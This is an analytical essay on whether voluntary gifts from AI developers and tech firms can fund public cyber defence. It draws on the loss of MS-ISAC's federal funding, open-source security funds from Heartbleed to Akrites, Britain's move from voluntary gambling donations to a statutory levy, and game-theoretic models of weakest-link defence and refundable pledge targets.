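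None of these studies shows what happens when the funding stops. In *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed* (2013), Murray, Dieleman and colleagues defended the finding that aid displaces health spending, but noted that nobody knew whether governments would restore that spending if aid fell. Lu and colleagues had warned that a country that received a lot of aid and let health's share of its budget fall might be left with low public spending 5 or 10 years later.

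### A threat-sharing centre that lost its federal money

The US government has already withdrawn a large subsidy for American cyber defence. For more than 20 years, federal funding let state and local governments belong to the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC) for free. The centre, run by the nonprofit Center for Internet Security, collects reports of attacks from its members, warns the others and helps them respond.

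At the start of 2025, the centre had a federal agreement worth $48.5 million a year, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The Trump administration withdrew about $1 million in February and another $10 million in March, then let the rest expire on 30 September. Some accounts, such as Route Fifty's *Federal funding runs out for cyber info-sharing center*, mention only the $10 million cut, which was about a fifth of the annual amount.

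The Center for Internet Security covered part of the gap with $1 million a month of its own money, but it couldn't sustain this, and the centre moved to paid membership. The cheapest tier, for governments with budgets under $25 million, rose to $1,495 a year. Cybersecurity Dive's *MS-ISAC enters uncertain new era after losing federal funding* (2026) reports that the number of member organisations had fallen from 18,574 to 5,618 by mid-June 2026, a loss of about 70%. All the states had been members before the federal funding cut, and 21 remained.

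The fees turned a service that any eligible government could join into a club good, though some of its output is still public. Advisories typically appear on the open website within 72 hours of being emailed to members, and edited versions of longer reports follow after about two weeks, according to the Center for Internet Security's *MS-ISAC Membership FAQ*. Two weeks is too long for a town under attack to wait. Each departure also makes membership less valuable to the remaining members, because they have fewer reports to learn from.

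OpenAI's pilot with the centre gives an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders access to Daybreak, with training and hands-on help. OpenAI announced it on 3 September 2026, eleven months after the federal money ran out, so it can't have caused the cut. The official reasons for the cut didn't involve companies either. The administration called the centre's work redundant, and CISA, which had funded the centre, said it would instead support states directly through grants, free scans and regional advisers. The centre's members denied that its work was redundant, and a CISA employee told Cybersecurity Dive that the agency had "nothing new" to offer in the near future to make up for the loss.

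Bob Huber, chief security officer at the security company Tenable, told Route Fifty that the cut had caught companies "a little flat footed" but that more of them were now looking for ways to help. Here private support followed a cut in public funding, whereas in budget crowding out, private gifts lead governments to spend less.

The pilot could still affect public funding. Senator Mark Warner has drafted a bill that would require the government to fund the centre again. If legislators think OpenAI has solved the problem, the bill may lose support, and that effect would not appear in any budget. So far the pilot is a poor substitute for the federal agreement, which paid for threat reports and emergency help for more than 18,000 organisations, at about $2,600 each. The pilot helps a first group of defenders use one company's model.

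The states' response also gives some idea of what might happen when a developer's support ends. Many had already passed their budgets for the year when the fees arrived. Washington State left because of a budget deficit, so nearly 500 local bodies lost access. Kentucky reviewed its programmes and decided that membership wasn't worth the price. Connecticut found the money but wasn't sure it could keep paying. These governments had received the service free for years, and more than half of the states didn't take over the cost when the subsidy stopped. Some may have valued the service at less than the fee, but a small town without security staff may have had no money to pay for it.

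### A software foundation that turned down a grant

In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, the nonprofit behind the Python programming language, withdrew from a $1.5 million grant that the US National Science Foundation had recommended for security work. It objected to a condition that would have restricted diversity, equity and inclusion programmes across all its activities, not just the funded project. In January 2026 Anthropic gave it $1.5 million, largely for Python's security. This gift was separate from the $4 million that Anthropic later donated under Project Glasswing.

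The foundation gave up the $1.5 million government grant about three months before Anthropic's gift, for reasons unrelated to Anthropic. An economist who had only the foundation's accounts could mistake this for dollar-for-dollar displacement, because public funding was $1.5 million lower than planned and private funding $1.5 million higher. The government probably saved nothing either, since a science agency can give the money to another applicant.

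The same mistake is possible with MS-ISAC. Someone who compared support for the centre in 2024 and 2026 would find that public support had fallen and private support had risen. Roodman made the same kind of objection to the health aid study, and it will apply to any future study of Daybreak that compares places that received large gifts with places that received small ones. OpenAI has said it will give priority to defenders with few resources, so its support should tend to go to places where public spending is already low or falling. A researcher would need to know what each state had planned to spend before it heard about the gift.

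### Public cyber budgets since the pledges

The cuts to CISA began well before the developers' large pledges. Cybersecurity Dive reported in June 2026 that the cuts had been going on for 16 months. Britain's extra £90 million came alongside its appeal to AI companies for help.

Neither country's record supports the claim that gifts have lowered public cyber budgets. CISA justified ending the MS-ISAC agreement by citing the free services that the government itself provides. The records don't refute the claim either, because most American states passed their current budgets before OpenAI made its pledge. Officials who want to cite a company's programme as a reason to spend less have had a strong example only since September 2026.

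A better test began in October with an agreement described in OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). Federal, state, local and tribal governments pay no licence fee for ChatGPT and half the usual price for usage. Every verified government body can also get Daybreak Blue, the general tier of OpenAI's security programme, at half price. Daybreak Red, which has the more specialised models, stays at the standard price. The agreement runs until the end of 2028, so governments will still have this discount when the six-month Daybreak target passes in March.

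A finance department can plan around a 27-month discount far more easily than around a six-month gift, which makes displacement more likely by Federspiel and Borghi's reasoning. But the government must still pay the other half of a half-price offer. Suppose one county had planned to buy $100,000 of Daybreak Blue at the standard price. It now pays $50,000 for the same use, so its security budget can fall by $50,000 without any loss of defence. A second county had planned to buy nothing, but buys the same amount because of the discount. Its spending rises by $50,000, all of which goes to OpenAI.

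Neither county's total would be enough to tell whether the public was better protected. The first county might use its savings to hire someone to repair the flaws the model finds, or it might spend them on roads. The second might pay for its half by dropping its MS-ISAC membership.

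## What shared industry funds have raised

OpenAI and Anthropic choose who receives their own credits, and each gets public recognition for them. A firm that pays into a shared fund gets much less control and recognition. The fund pays for work that anyone can use, such as software patches, including companies that contribute nothing. Shared funds are therefore a fairly direct test of whether firms will pay for a public good when others can free-ride. Technology companies have set up several for open-source software since 2014. British gambling companies paid for work on gambling harm in a similar way until April 2025, when the government made payment compulsory.

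### The fund that followed Heartbleed

In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, an open-source library that encrypts traffic for millions of websites. Attackers could use the flaw to steal passwords and card numbers from servers. The Christian Science Monitor's *Major tech companies back 'Heartbleed' prevention measure* reported that the volunteers who maintained OpenSSL had been receiving about $2,000 a year in donations.

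The Linux Foundation launched the Core Infrastructure Initiative within three weeks of the disclosure of the Heartbleed bug, after its head, Jim Zemlin, spent a night phoning companies for support. About a dozen firms, including Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, agreed to give $300,000 each over three years. More joined, and by the following year the initiative had roughly $5.5 million in commitments, according to eWeek (2015).

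The money made a big difference to OpenSSL, which received $550,000, or 275 years of donations at the old rate. But the total of $5.5 million was very little for all the critical software that companies use for free. Spread over three years, it comes to about $1.8 million a year, which would pay for two and a half skilled maintainers at the hypothetical cost of $60,000 a month used in the earlier example.

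In 2020 the Linux Foundation replaced the initiative with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). OpenSSF said the initiative had relied largely on grants, whereas it would rely on membership dues and some targeted contributions (quoted in Cloutier's *Open Source Security Foundation* (2020)). Dues can come in every year without a new emergency. By October 2021 OpenSSF had raised $10 million in new commitments from members including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase (Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation Raises $10 Million in New Commitments* (2021)).

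### The $150 million plan

The Log4Shell flaw became public soon afterwards, and the White House invited companies to discuss open-source security. In May 2022 OpenSSF and the Linux Foundation published a ten-stream plan that needed about $150 million over two years. The Linux Foundation announced that Amazon, Ericsson, Google, Intel, Microsoft and VMware had pledged a little over $30 million, a fifth of the goal.

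The pledges were partly in staff and services. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Software Security* describes Amazon's contribution as $10 million plus engineers' time, and Google's as a dedicated team to work with maintainers. Brian Behlendorf, who then ran OpenSSF, said in TechTarget's *OpenSSF GM talks funding, legal software supply chain issues* (2023) that the companies had not handed over cash when they made the pledges, but had told the foundation to "come up with things and prove them out."

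Behlendorf also played down the $150 million, comparing it to an entrepreneur's first business plan. In 2022, OpenSSF raised $7.5 million for Alpha-Omega, a fund that pays for security staff at large open-source projects and looks for flaws across thousands of smaller ones. He hoped to raise the same amount in 2023, which would bring the two-year total to $15 million, a tenth of the original goal. Some of the pledged staff and money, however, went to other work.

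After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, several companies that had made pledges began to move developers from open-source security to AI, according to Aeva Black, who worked at Microsoft before leading open-source security at CISA, the federal cyber agency. Nearly four years after Log4Shell, Black told Cybersecurity Dive that the companies' commitments had "not materialized at the amount promised."

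Microsoft didn't dispute Black's account but said it was still deeply involved. Google said it continued to invest substantially, and an Amazon manager said the company was spending more than it had just after Log4Shell. Neither Behlendorf nor Black gave a figure for what the six firms delivered, so the size of the shortfall is unknown. The money and attention that followed Log4Shell did bring improvements, notably better security at the sites where programmers download packages.

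The episode fits the view that firms' own motives decide how much they give. The companies had gained from looking responsible after Log4Shell, and a year later they had more to gain from putting the same engineers on AI. The episode fits donor crowding out less well. If companies gave less because government gave more, CISA's involvement should have reduced their efforts, but Black said CISA's advocacy had helped experts inside the companies persuade their employers to keep their promises. According to Black, that pressure ended when the Trump administration cut CISA, and a Biden-era promise of $11 million for open-source security also went unfulfilled.

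### The March 2026 grant

AI had drawn engineers away from open-source security, but by 2026 companies were funding it again because of a surge in AI-generated bug reports. In March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF are to spend the money on helping maintainers deal with these reports. The foundation also lists GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and Google DeepMind, which Google owns, as donors.

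The $12.5 million grant was large by the standards of this field. Alpha-Omega had made a little over $20 million in grants in its first four years, for work such as better malware detection for Python packages and repairs to two serious flaws in Node.js, a widely used tool for running web software. But $12.5 million is a twelfth of what the 2022 plan asked for. FOSS Force (2026), a site that covers free software, called Alpha-Omega's spending "paltry" and calculated that it was less than 2% of the Linux Foundation's annual budget. The site thought members could pay much more, since most depend on projects that need money.

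In explaining why it contributes, AWS, Amazon's cloud business, wrote that secure open-source projects are the foundation for delivering its services, and that no single company can solve the problem. Amazon therefore has a reason to pay something itself and a reason to want others to pay as well.

### Equal shares from unequal firms

Amazon gave $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the five companies may have contributed equally. Three weeks later Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, wrote that Anthropic was donating $2.5 million to the same two recipients, but didn't specify whether this was its part of the March grant or a second gift. If it was the same money, adding the March grant to the $4 million in cash that Anthropic reports under Glasswing would count $2.5 million twice. The announcements contain no figures for Google, Microsoft or OpenAI, so an equal split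 is likely but unconfirmed. The 2014 fund did split contributions equally, with Google and Rackspace, a far smaller hosting company, each paying $300,000.

Equal gifts from such different firms are hard to explain with the standard model, in which small differences in wealth produce large differences in gifts. They are no easier to explain with the profit version or with Olson's account, in which the firm with the largest stake pays all or most of the cost.

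An equal split looks more like a membership fee that each firm pays because the others do, which is closer to the behaviour of the conditional cooperators in laboratory experiments. This is good news in one respect, because it means large firms can agree on a contribution without a law. But the firm least willing to pay then has a lot of influence over the total.

Suppose five firms would pay at most $10 million, $6 million, $4 million, $3 million and $2.5 million to take part in a fund. A fee of $2.5 million brings in all five and raises $12.5 million. At $3 million the last firm drops out and the total falls to $12 million, and at $10 million only one firm is left. An equal fee of $2.5 million therefore raises the most, though together the firms would pay up to $25.5 million. A fund that charged by revenue or by use of the software could raise more from the same firms.

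The cash may not be the whole contribution, since some of these companies also provide engineers and tools, in unequal amounts. The sums may also be too small for anyone to argue about. OpenAI's share, if it was $2.5 million, is one four-hundredth of its pledge to its own Daybreak programme. Even if each dollar pledged to Daybreak cost OpenAI only ten cents to supply, it would be spending 40 times as much on its own programme as on the shared fund. One would expect this if firms care about recognition and future customers, which they get mainly from programmes that carry their own name.

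### Akrites and the missing users

In June 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) launched Akrites, a scheme for repairing critical open-source software before attackers can exploit its flaws. Previously, several companies might find the same flaw, write conflicting patches and send the maintainer separate reports. Akrites gives them one confidential process and a shared response team. As a last resort, it will also maintain important packages that have been abandoned. The head of Endor Labs, a security firm and founding member, said that developers had patched fewer than 5% of the thousands of confirmed flaws found in recent months, which suggests that repair needs more help than discovery.

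Akrites has 19 founding members, counting Microsoft and GitHub as one. They promised engineers, expertise and funding, but the launch announcement doesn't include funding amounts. Alpha-Omega is providing the initial money, so some of it presumably comes from the companies that funded the March grant.

| Year | Shared effort | Companies paying at the start | Sum promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Core Infrastructure Initiative | About 12 | $300,000 each over three years |
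| 2022 | Open-source security plan | 6 | Just over $30 million, against a goal of about $150 million |
| March 2026 | Grant to Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF | 5 | $12.5 million |
| June 2026 | Akrites | 19 founding members | No sum published |

Only Amazon, Google and Microsoft appear in all four rows, and Apple appears in none. Nvidia didn't sign the August letter at its launch but is a founding member of Akrites, which is a further reason not to read too much into the missing signature. Meta, then called Facebook, helped found the 2014 initiative but is not among the March 2026 donors or the founders of Akrites.

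The list of companies that use the software is much longer. Open-source code makes up 70% to 90% of the software that organisations run, according to FedScoop's *Tech companies put initial $30M toward securing open source software supply chain*, so nearly every bank, hospital, retailer and power company depends on it. Akrites includes two banks, Citi and JPMorganChase, and two telecoms companies, Ericsson and Vodafone. The rest are mostly technology and security firms, and none are hospitals, retailers or power companies.

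The standard model predicts this pattern, in which a few members with large stakes pay and everyone else benefits. But Jack Cable, another former CISA official, told Cybersecurity Dive that many companies have committed nothing because they "still don't recognize" how much value they get from open-source software. Better information might persuade some of them to pay, but it wouldn't change the mind of a deliberate free-rider, which already knows what it gets and leaves others to fund it.

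The lists of payers also leave out companies that repair the code they use. An IBM engineer told Cybersecurity Dive that more businesses now accept that they can't leave every flaw to volunteers. When a company sends its fixes back to the original project, they protect everyone who uses the code, even if the company never joins a fund.

Attempts to bring in new kinds of payer have made slow progress. Behlendorf had hoped that insurers would contribute, since they pay out when attacks succeed. OpenSSF reported that in 2026 the organisations that run package registries, the sites from which developers download open-source code, called for commercial users to become "paying customers." A registry can charge heavy users for its service in a way that the author of a free patch can't, so the proposal would treat part of the infrastructure as a club good.

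### Britain's voluntary gambling fund

The record of British gambling companies is longer and ended in a levy. The Gambling Act 2005 let ministers charge licensed operators to fund work on gambling addiction and related harm, but no government used this power for almost 20 years. Instead, the regulator, the Gambling Commission, required each operator to give something every year to research, education or treatment, but it had no power to set the amount.

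Most of the money went to GambleAware, a charity that paid for counselling, a helpline, research and public campaigns. It asked operators for at least 0.1% of their gross gambling yield (customers' stakes minus winnings paid out), and the smallest firms for at least £250.

Gambling operators gave about £10 million in 2019. That July, after meetings with the culture secretary, the five largest promised to raise their contributions from 0.1% of yield to 1% over four years. Mergers later reduced the five to four. GambleAware's *How we are funded* and the charity's later accounts list the yearly totals since the promise.

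| Year to March | Voluntary gifts to GambleAware | Share from the four largest operators |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | £19.1 million | – |
| 2022 | £34.7 million | 89% |
| 2023 | £46.5 million | 92% |
| 2024 | £49.5 million | 94% |
| 2025 | £28.2 million | – |

iGB Affiliate reported that in the 2024 financial year Flutter gave £18.0 million, Entain £16.8 million, William Hill £6.0 million and the company behind Bet365 £5.8 million. The amounts differ because the firms had promised a percentage of their yield.

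The Gambling Commission counts more than 2,000 other gambling operators in Britain. Together they gave GambleAware £2.9 million that year. Some also gave to other charities, and the industry's trade body, the Betting and Gaming Council, put the total from operators outside the big four at around £10 million a year (SBC News (2024)). That averages less than £5,000 per operator.

Betfred gave £50,000 and the online bookmaker Betway £25,000 between April and June 2023, according to Lottery Daily's *GambleAware notes 9% YoY drop in RET donations ahead of levy consultations* (2023). These look like token sums for such well-known firms, and the average gift that quarter was only £2,757. However, GambleAware explained that the largest operators usually pay near the end of the financial year, so one quarter is a poor guide to annual giving. SBC News (2022) reported the charity's general complaint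 about "inconsistency" in what the other operators gave.

The big four pledged £100 million for treatment over four years and gave £122.5 million, according to the trade body (PoliticsHome). GambleAware's figures support this, since the four gave it about £120 million in the last three of those years alone, though not all of it was for treatment.

This record is much better than that of the 2022 open-source pledges, and several differences may explain why. The gambling firms had promised a percentage of their yield by a fixed date, and GambleAware published what each donor gave. The government also already had the legal power to impose a levy if donations fell short. As in Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett's model, the firms gave enough to make compulsion seem unnecessary, and this worked for about four years.

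### Why the government imposed a levy anyway

The UK government replaced the voluntary scheme even though it was raising more than ever. The government's *Consultation on the structure, distribution and governance of the statutory levy*, published in October 2023, put total contributions for the previous financial year at over £53 million. Ministers welcomed the increase but wrote that enough money was "not the only requirement".

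They wanted money that was independent of the industry, that the health service and researchers would trust, and that services could count on for years. NHS England had already stopped taking money from GambleAware, which had been giving it £1.2 million a year for specialist treatment. It refused any more from April 2022 because of concerns about voluntary funding from the industry, even though GambleAware insisted that operators had no influence over its work and in 2018 had stopped appointing trustees who worked for them.

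The government also thought the work needed more money, and set a target of £90 million to £100 million a year. It considered a "polluter pays" levy, which would charge most to the firms that caused most harm, but concluded that the evidence couldn't show what share of the harm each product was responsible for. It knew that online gambling had higher rates of problem gambling, and that betting shops and casinos cost more to run, so it charged online firms more. The UK government's *Statutory gambling levy* sets out the final rates:

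| Annual rate | Who pays |
|---|---|
| 1.1% | Online operators and gambling software firms |
| 0.5% | Casinos and betting shops |
| 0.2% | Racecourse bookmakers, adult arcades and bingo halls |
| 0.1% | Family arcades, pool betting, gaming machine suppliers and charity lotteries |

Most firms' payments are based on the previous year's gross gambling yield. Anyone who would owe less than £10 pays nothing, and the National Lottery is exempt. An operator that doesn't pay can lose its licence.

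The levy began in April 2025 and raised just under £120 million in its first year. Online gambling alone had a yield of £7.8 billion in the year to March 2025, according to the Gambling Commission, and 1.1% of that is about £86 million. Half of the money raised goes to treatment, 30% to prevention and 20% to research, and public bodies decide how to spend it. The Gambling Commission had advised that the industry "should not play any part" in deciding how to collect or distribute the money.

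The levy's £120 million replaced about £53 million in voluntary gifts, which stopped counting once the levy existed, for a net gain of about £67 million, or 56 pence for each pound collected. In the standard model, a small levy on firms that already give merely replaces their gifts. This levy produced a gain because it took more than most operators had been giving and reached the many that had given almost nothing.

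### The case for the voluntary system

Funding under the old scheme had risen fivefold in four years, and the largest firms had more than met their pledge. During the government's review of gambling law, the trade body offered to go further, with all its online members paying 1% of yield and its land-based casinos 0.4%. Its members made up 90% of the industry, and the government described its own first proposal, which had a target of £90 million to £100 million, as broadly in line with this offer. Voluntary payments might therefore have raised most of the extra money without a levy.

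That would have been risky, though, as the scheme's final year shows. The big four's pledge ended in March 2024, before the planned levy came into force. The industry had promised ministers that it would maintain its contributions in the meantime, according to UK Parliament's *Statutory gambling levy and stake limit for online slots* (2024), but donations to GambleAware fell by more than 40%. The charity maintained its services only by spending £19.4 million more than it received, according to GambleAware's *Annual Report and Financial Statements*. The fall doesn't prove that firms would have cut back if no levy had been planned, because firms that expect a compulsory charge have less reason to give. But it suggests that much of the earlier giving depended on the hope of avoiding a levy.

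The trade body accepted a compulsory levy in principle, but it also worried about the charities that already provided treatment and prevention, and wanted the government to protect them. This was a reasonable concern. GambleAware, which had campaigned for a levy since 2017, decided in July 2025 to close by the end of March 2026 because public bodies were taking over its role. In December 2025 Ian Murray (2025), a culture minister, told Parliament that prevention grants for charities would be available from April 2026 but that arrangements for treatment charities were still to come, which left providers less than four months to plan for the change.

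Operators also objected to the cost. When the government proposed higher licence fees in 2026, they cited the levy and recent changes to gambling duties as existing burdens, SBC News (2026) reported.

The largest firms had less to lose from the levy than smaller ones. Suppose an operator has a yield of £1 billion online and £1 billion in betting shops, and has been giving 1% of both, or £20 million. Under the levy it owes £11 million on its online yield and £5 million on its betting shops, so it saves £4 million. A purely online rival of the same size that had been giving 0.1% would pay £22 million instead of £2 million. A firm that already gives generously can therefore save money under a compulsory levy, which may be one reason the trade body supported it.

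### What carries over to AI developers

Two AI developers account for nearly all the published sums, much as four operators did in British gambling, and there is little publicly visible giving from many other firms. The British case also suggests how to make a voluntary pledge more reliable. A developer could promise a percentage of its revenue by a certain date and let the recipient publish what arrived. Paying in cash would avoid disputes over the list price of credits. At 1%, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would owe $500 million a year.

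The NHS's refusal matters most for research and for the testing of AI models. A public body may reasonably hesitate to rely on safety research that a developer chose to fund, even if the developer never interferes. The refusal matters less for software repairs, because other programmers can check a patch regardless of who paid for it. However, FOSS Force notes that some open-source projects also refuse corporate money for fear that it comes with conditions.

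A levy on AI developers would be harder to run than the one on gambling operators. Every gambling operator that serves British customers needs a British licence, and the regulator already knew each one's yield, so the government could bill operators and withdraw the licence of any that didn't pay. AI developers have no equivalent licence, and their revenue comes from many products and countries. A developer that publishes its model weights for free may have little revenue to tax, even if attackers use its model.

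The people who benefit are also more spread out. Britain's levy pays mainly to treat people in Britain. If Britain taxed AI developers to repair open-source software, the whole world would get the patches, and other governments could free-ride on Britain's spending as firms now free-ride on one another's. That is a reason for several countries to act together, or for a country to spend its levy on local needs such as engineers for water utilities.

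British officials had health surveys and treatment records but still couldn't divide the harm among gambling products. Dividing harm among AI models would be no easier, because investigators often won't know which model, if any, an attacker used. Governments could avoid tracing each attack by charging different rates for broad types of model, as Britain did for gambling products, but they would first have to agree on which types carry more risk.

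Ministers announced the gambling levy in April 2023 and collected it two years later, and donations fell sharply in the second of those years. GambleAware could cover the gap with its reserves and £33.5 million that the regulator had directed to it from enforcement settlements with operators. A volunteer who maintains a software library has no such funds, so the most practical lesson may be that a government planning an AI levy would need replacement money ready before AI developers stopped giving.

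## How the kind of defence and the rules of a fund change the result

In the five-firm example, every gift counts toward a single total, so a dollar does the same good wherever it goes. Some kinds of defence work like that, but in others only the largest effort counts, or only the smallest. People who disagree about voluntary funding may be picturing different kinds of defence. Someone picturing a developer building one excellent scanning tool has more reason for hope than someone picturing thousands of small water utilities without security staff.

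In the standard model, a fund keeps and spends whatever it receives. A fund that instead returns the money if it misses its target can sometimes raise more from the same firms.

### Three ways that efforts combine

In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared public goods that depend on the sum of everyone's efforts with those that depend on the smallest effort (the "weakest link") or the largest (the "best shot"). Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* applied these three cases to computer security and illustrated them with a city's walls. If the strength of a single wall depends on the builders' combined work, the sum matters. If the enemy can climb over the lowest point, the smallest effort matters. If there are several walls and the enemy must get past the best one, only the largest effort matters.

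Suppose a developer, a bank and a water utility all benefit from protection. At a protection level of F, one more unit is worth 60/F to the developer, 30/F to the bank and 6/F to the utility, and a unit of effort costs 1. Acting alone, the developer would stop at 60, the bank at 30 and the utility at 6. The figures are in millions of dollars.

| What protection depends on | Who pays voluntarily | Resulting protection | Efficient protection |
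|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of efforts | Developer pays 60 | 60 | 96 |
| Smallest effort | Each pays 6 | 6 | 32 |
| Largest effort | Developer pays 60 | 60 | 96 |

When defence depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, the developer pays for everything and the others free-ride, as in the earlier example of firms that count only profit. Varian shows that the payer in this case is always the party with the most to gain relative to its costs.

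When the smallest effort determines the level of defence, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets that level for everyone. The utility stops at 6, and the others match it because anything more would be wasted. All three could also get stuck at a lower level, such as 2, if each expects the others to spend only that much. The efficient level is only 32 because each increase requires all three to spend more.

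Free-riding isn't the reason protection stays at 6, since the utility can't rely on anyone else's effort. In Varian's model, identical organisations in the weakest-link case voluntarily reach the efficient level, however many there are. If they differ, though, a larger system tends to be less reliable, because each newcomer might have higher costs than anyone already there. When efforts add up instead, a larger system tends to be more reliable, because a newcomer might do the work more cheaply.

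The best-shot case gives the same figures as the sum, but separate gifts don't add up. If five developers each spend $12 million on their own version of a tool, the public gets the protection of one $12 million tool, whereas pooling the money would give it a $60 million tool. This is a good reason to have a shared fund even when every firm is willing to give.

Patching many open-source projects is close to the sum case, since each repaired library helps whoever uses it. Building a scanning tool or designing a better protective mask is close to the best-shot case, because once a good one is freely available, the second-best one adds little. Weakest-link problems arise in connected networks, where an attacker who breaks into a small supplier can reach its large customers.

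The security of small utilities depends partly on the least protected one. A breach in one town doesn't cut off the next town's water, but an attacker who doesn't care which utility they disrupt will look for the least protected. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call such intermediate cases "weaker-link" and "better-shot", and their examples include computer viruses. In a weaker-link case the lowest effort matters most, but extra effort elsewhere still helps.

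A single rich developer can therefore supply a shared tool by itself or pay for a large share of software repair, but it can't fix a weakest-link problem by spending more on its own systems.

### Getting help to the weakest defender

In the weakest-link example, if the developer spent $60 million on its own defences, protection would stay at 6. If it instead spent $30 million on itself and $30 million on the utility, the bank would find it worthwhile to spend $30 million too, and protection would rise to 30, close to the efficient level. This would be in the developer's own interest, because each extra unit of protection would cost it $2 million, half for itself and half for the utility, and would be worth at least that much to it until protection reached 30.

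However, the utility would stop spending its own $6 million, because it would already have more protection than it wanted to buy. The developer could avoid this by helping only if the utility kept spending.

*Foreign aid and weakest-link international public goods* (Lei, Tucker and Vesely, 2007) tested this kind of help with 140 students in New Zealand. The experiment paired a rich player with a poor one. Each player first decided how much to give the other, and then how much to spend on their own part of a shared defence. The benefit to both depended on the smaller of the two amounts spent. In the version tested, theory predicts that the rich player gains by helping if the poor one has no more than 40% of their combined wealth.

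Some pairs could transfer only cash, which the recipient could keep. In others, the transfer went straight into the recipient's half of the defence. Theory predicted a level of 3 in every case. The table shows the averages for the last 20 of the 30 rounds.

| Wealth of rich and poor player | Level with cash transfers | Level with direct transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 6.25 and 3.75 | 2.42 | 2.20 |
| 8.25 and 1.75 | 2.46 | 2.77 |

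Direct transfers worked better when the gap in wealth was large, mainly because very poor players kept too much of any cash they received. Cash worked better when the gap was small, because the players wasted less on mismatched halves. Rich players who could choose preferred direct transfers even when the gap was small and cash would have left them better off.

The experiment by Lei and colleagues appears to support giving help in kind, because the gap between OpenAI and a small-town utility is enormous. But a direct transfer in the laboratory became defence immediately, so sending an engineer to install the fixes is closer to what they tested than offering free access to a model.

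### A model in which defenders copy one another

Subsidies might also work by giving other defenders an example to copy. Bashir, Shamszaman and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic commitments shape collective cybersecurity under AI inequality*, modelled a population in which attackers decide whether to attack and 100 defenders choose between strong and weak AI tools. Both attackers and defenders tend to copy others on their own side who are doing better, rather than calculate the best choice.

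In the main example, strong tools stop 82% of attacks and cost 0.41 in the model's units, while weak tools stop 75% and cost 0.20. For an individual defender, the extra protection isn't worth the extra cost, so most end up with weak tools and the attacks continue.

Bashir and colleagues then added a few committed defenders, such as government agencies or security companies, who always use strong tools. Other defenders copy them but keep returning to weak tools because strong ones are expensive. The last version adds a subsidy that covers the committed defenders' entire cost. The researchers ran 10,000 games with randomly chosen costs and benefits and averaged the results.

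| Committed defenders out of 100 | Share using strong tools | Rate of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 13.4% |
| 6, without subsidy | 81% | 10.8% |
| 6, with subsidy | 99.8% | 8.8% |
| 100, without subsidy | 100% | 9.1% |

Subsidising six defenders cut successful attacks by about 34%, roughly as much as committing every defender. If real defenders behaved like this, a developer could fully fund a few respected utilities and let the rest follow, rather than paying for all of them.

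That conclusion depends on how the model treats the subsidy. It adds the subsidised defenders' savings to the average payoff from strong tools, and the other defenders copy whichever tools have the higher average. But an ordinary utility that copied its subsidised neighbour would have to pay full price. In the main example, the payoff from weak tools is only 0.022 higher than from strong ones when attackers are active, and six subsidies raise the average for strong tools by 0.025, just enough to reverse the order. Unsubsidised utilities that compared their own costs and benefits would still choose weak tools.

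Bashir and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes identical attackers who never learn, and that it simplifies the subsidy. Their policy also conflicts with the weakest-link case, because it would fund organisations that others look up to, and these are seldom the least protected. The policy can work where the least protected organisations need an example to follow, but not where they need money.

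### A target with refunds

Suppose a shared repair centre costs $40 million and is worth $12 million to each of five developers, so none would build it alone. An organiser asks for pledges and promises to return them if they total less than $40 million. Each developer pledges $8 million. If one cut its pledge to $7 million, the centre would not be built, and that developer would save $8 million but lose a benefit worth $12 million.

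In an ordinary fund, a firm that holds back $1 million loses only its own small benefit from $1 million of defence. If the fund instead has a target and refunds contributions when it falls short, even a small cut can make it miss the target, and the firm then loses its benefit from all the defence the fund would have bought. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that under certain conditions a target with refunds always leads to an efficient outcome.

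The rule doesn't guarantee a fair split. Pledges of 11, 11, 10, 8 and 0 million dollars would also fund the centre. The firm that pays nothing would still get $12 million of benefit, and none of the others could cut its pledge without losing the centre.

Everyone might also pledge nothing. Bagnoli and Lipman exclude this outcome by assuming that firms allow for small mistakes by others. Since pledges are refunded if the fund fails, a firm loses nothing by making one. But Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, points out that pledging usually requires at least a little time or money. A firm that expects the others not to pledge will then not pledge either, so if every firm expects this, none will pledge.

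Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that everyone knows what the project is worth to everyone else. If firms have to guess, each may pledge too little in the hope that the others will cover the rest.

Defence creates a further difficulty because a fund can usually buy more or less of it, such as one more month of maintenance or one less. Bagnoli and Lipman found that when a good can be provided in several amounts, a single round of pledges no longer guarantees efficiency, though a series of rounds can. If the amount can vary continuously, the standard model applies again, along with its shortfall.

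An organiser could make the offer all-or-nothing, for example two years of repairs to the 500 most important libraries or no repairs at all. But an organiser that raised $39 million towards a $40 million target might not return the money. If firms expect it to run a smaller programme instead, the target gives them little extra reason to contribute. The 2022 open-source plan fell far short of its goal, and work went ahead on a smaller scale. That was probably better for software than returning the money, but it shows why firms might not take such a target seriously.

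In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) tested funding targets with refunds on groups of ten. Each project cost 300 experimental dollars and was worth between 20 and 100 to each participant, who knew only their own value. Every project was worth at least 469 to the group, so all deserved funding. Participants had two minutes to pledge and could watch the total rise. Campaigns that started slowly failed, usually by a wide margin, and participants made little effort to rescue them near the end.

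### Paying firms if the campaign fails

Tabarrok's remedy for slow starts is the dominant assurance contract, in which the organiser pays a bonus to everyone who pledged if the campaign fails. Suppose the organiser of the $40 million centre asks each of the five firms for $8 million and needs them all to accept. If any firm refuses, those that accepted pay nothing and receive $500,000 each. The table shows what one firm gains, in millions of dollars.

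| The firm's choice | All four others accept | At least one other refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 4 | 0.5 |
| Refuse | 0 | 0 |

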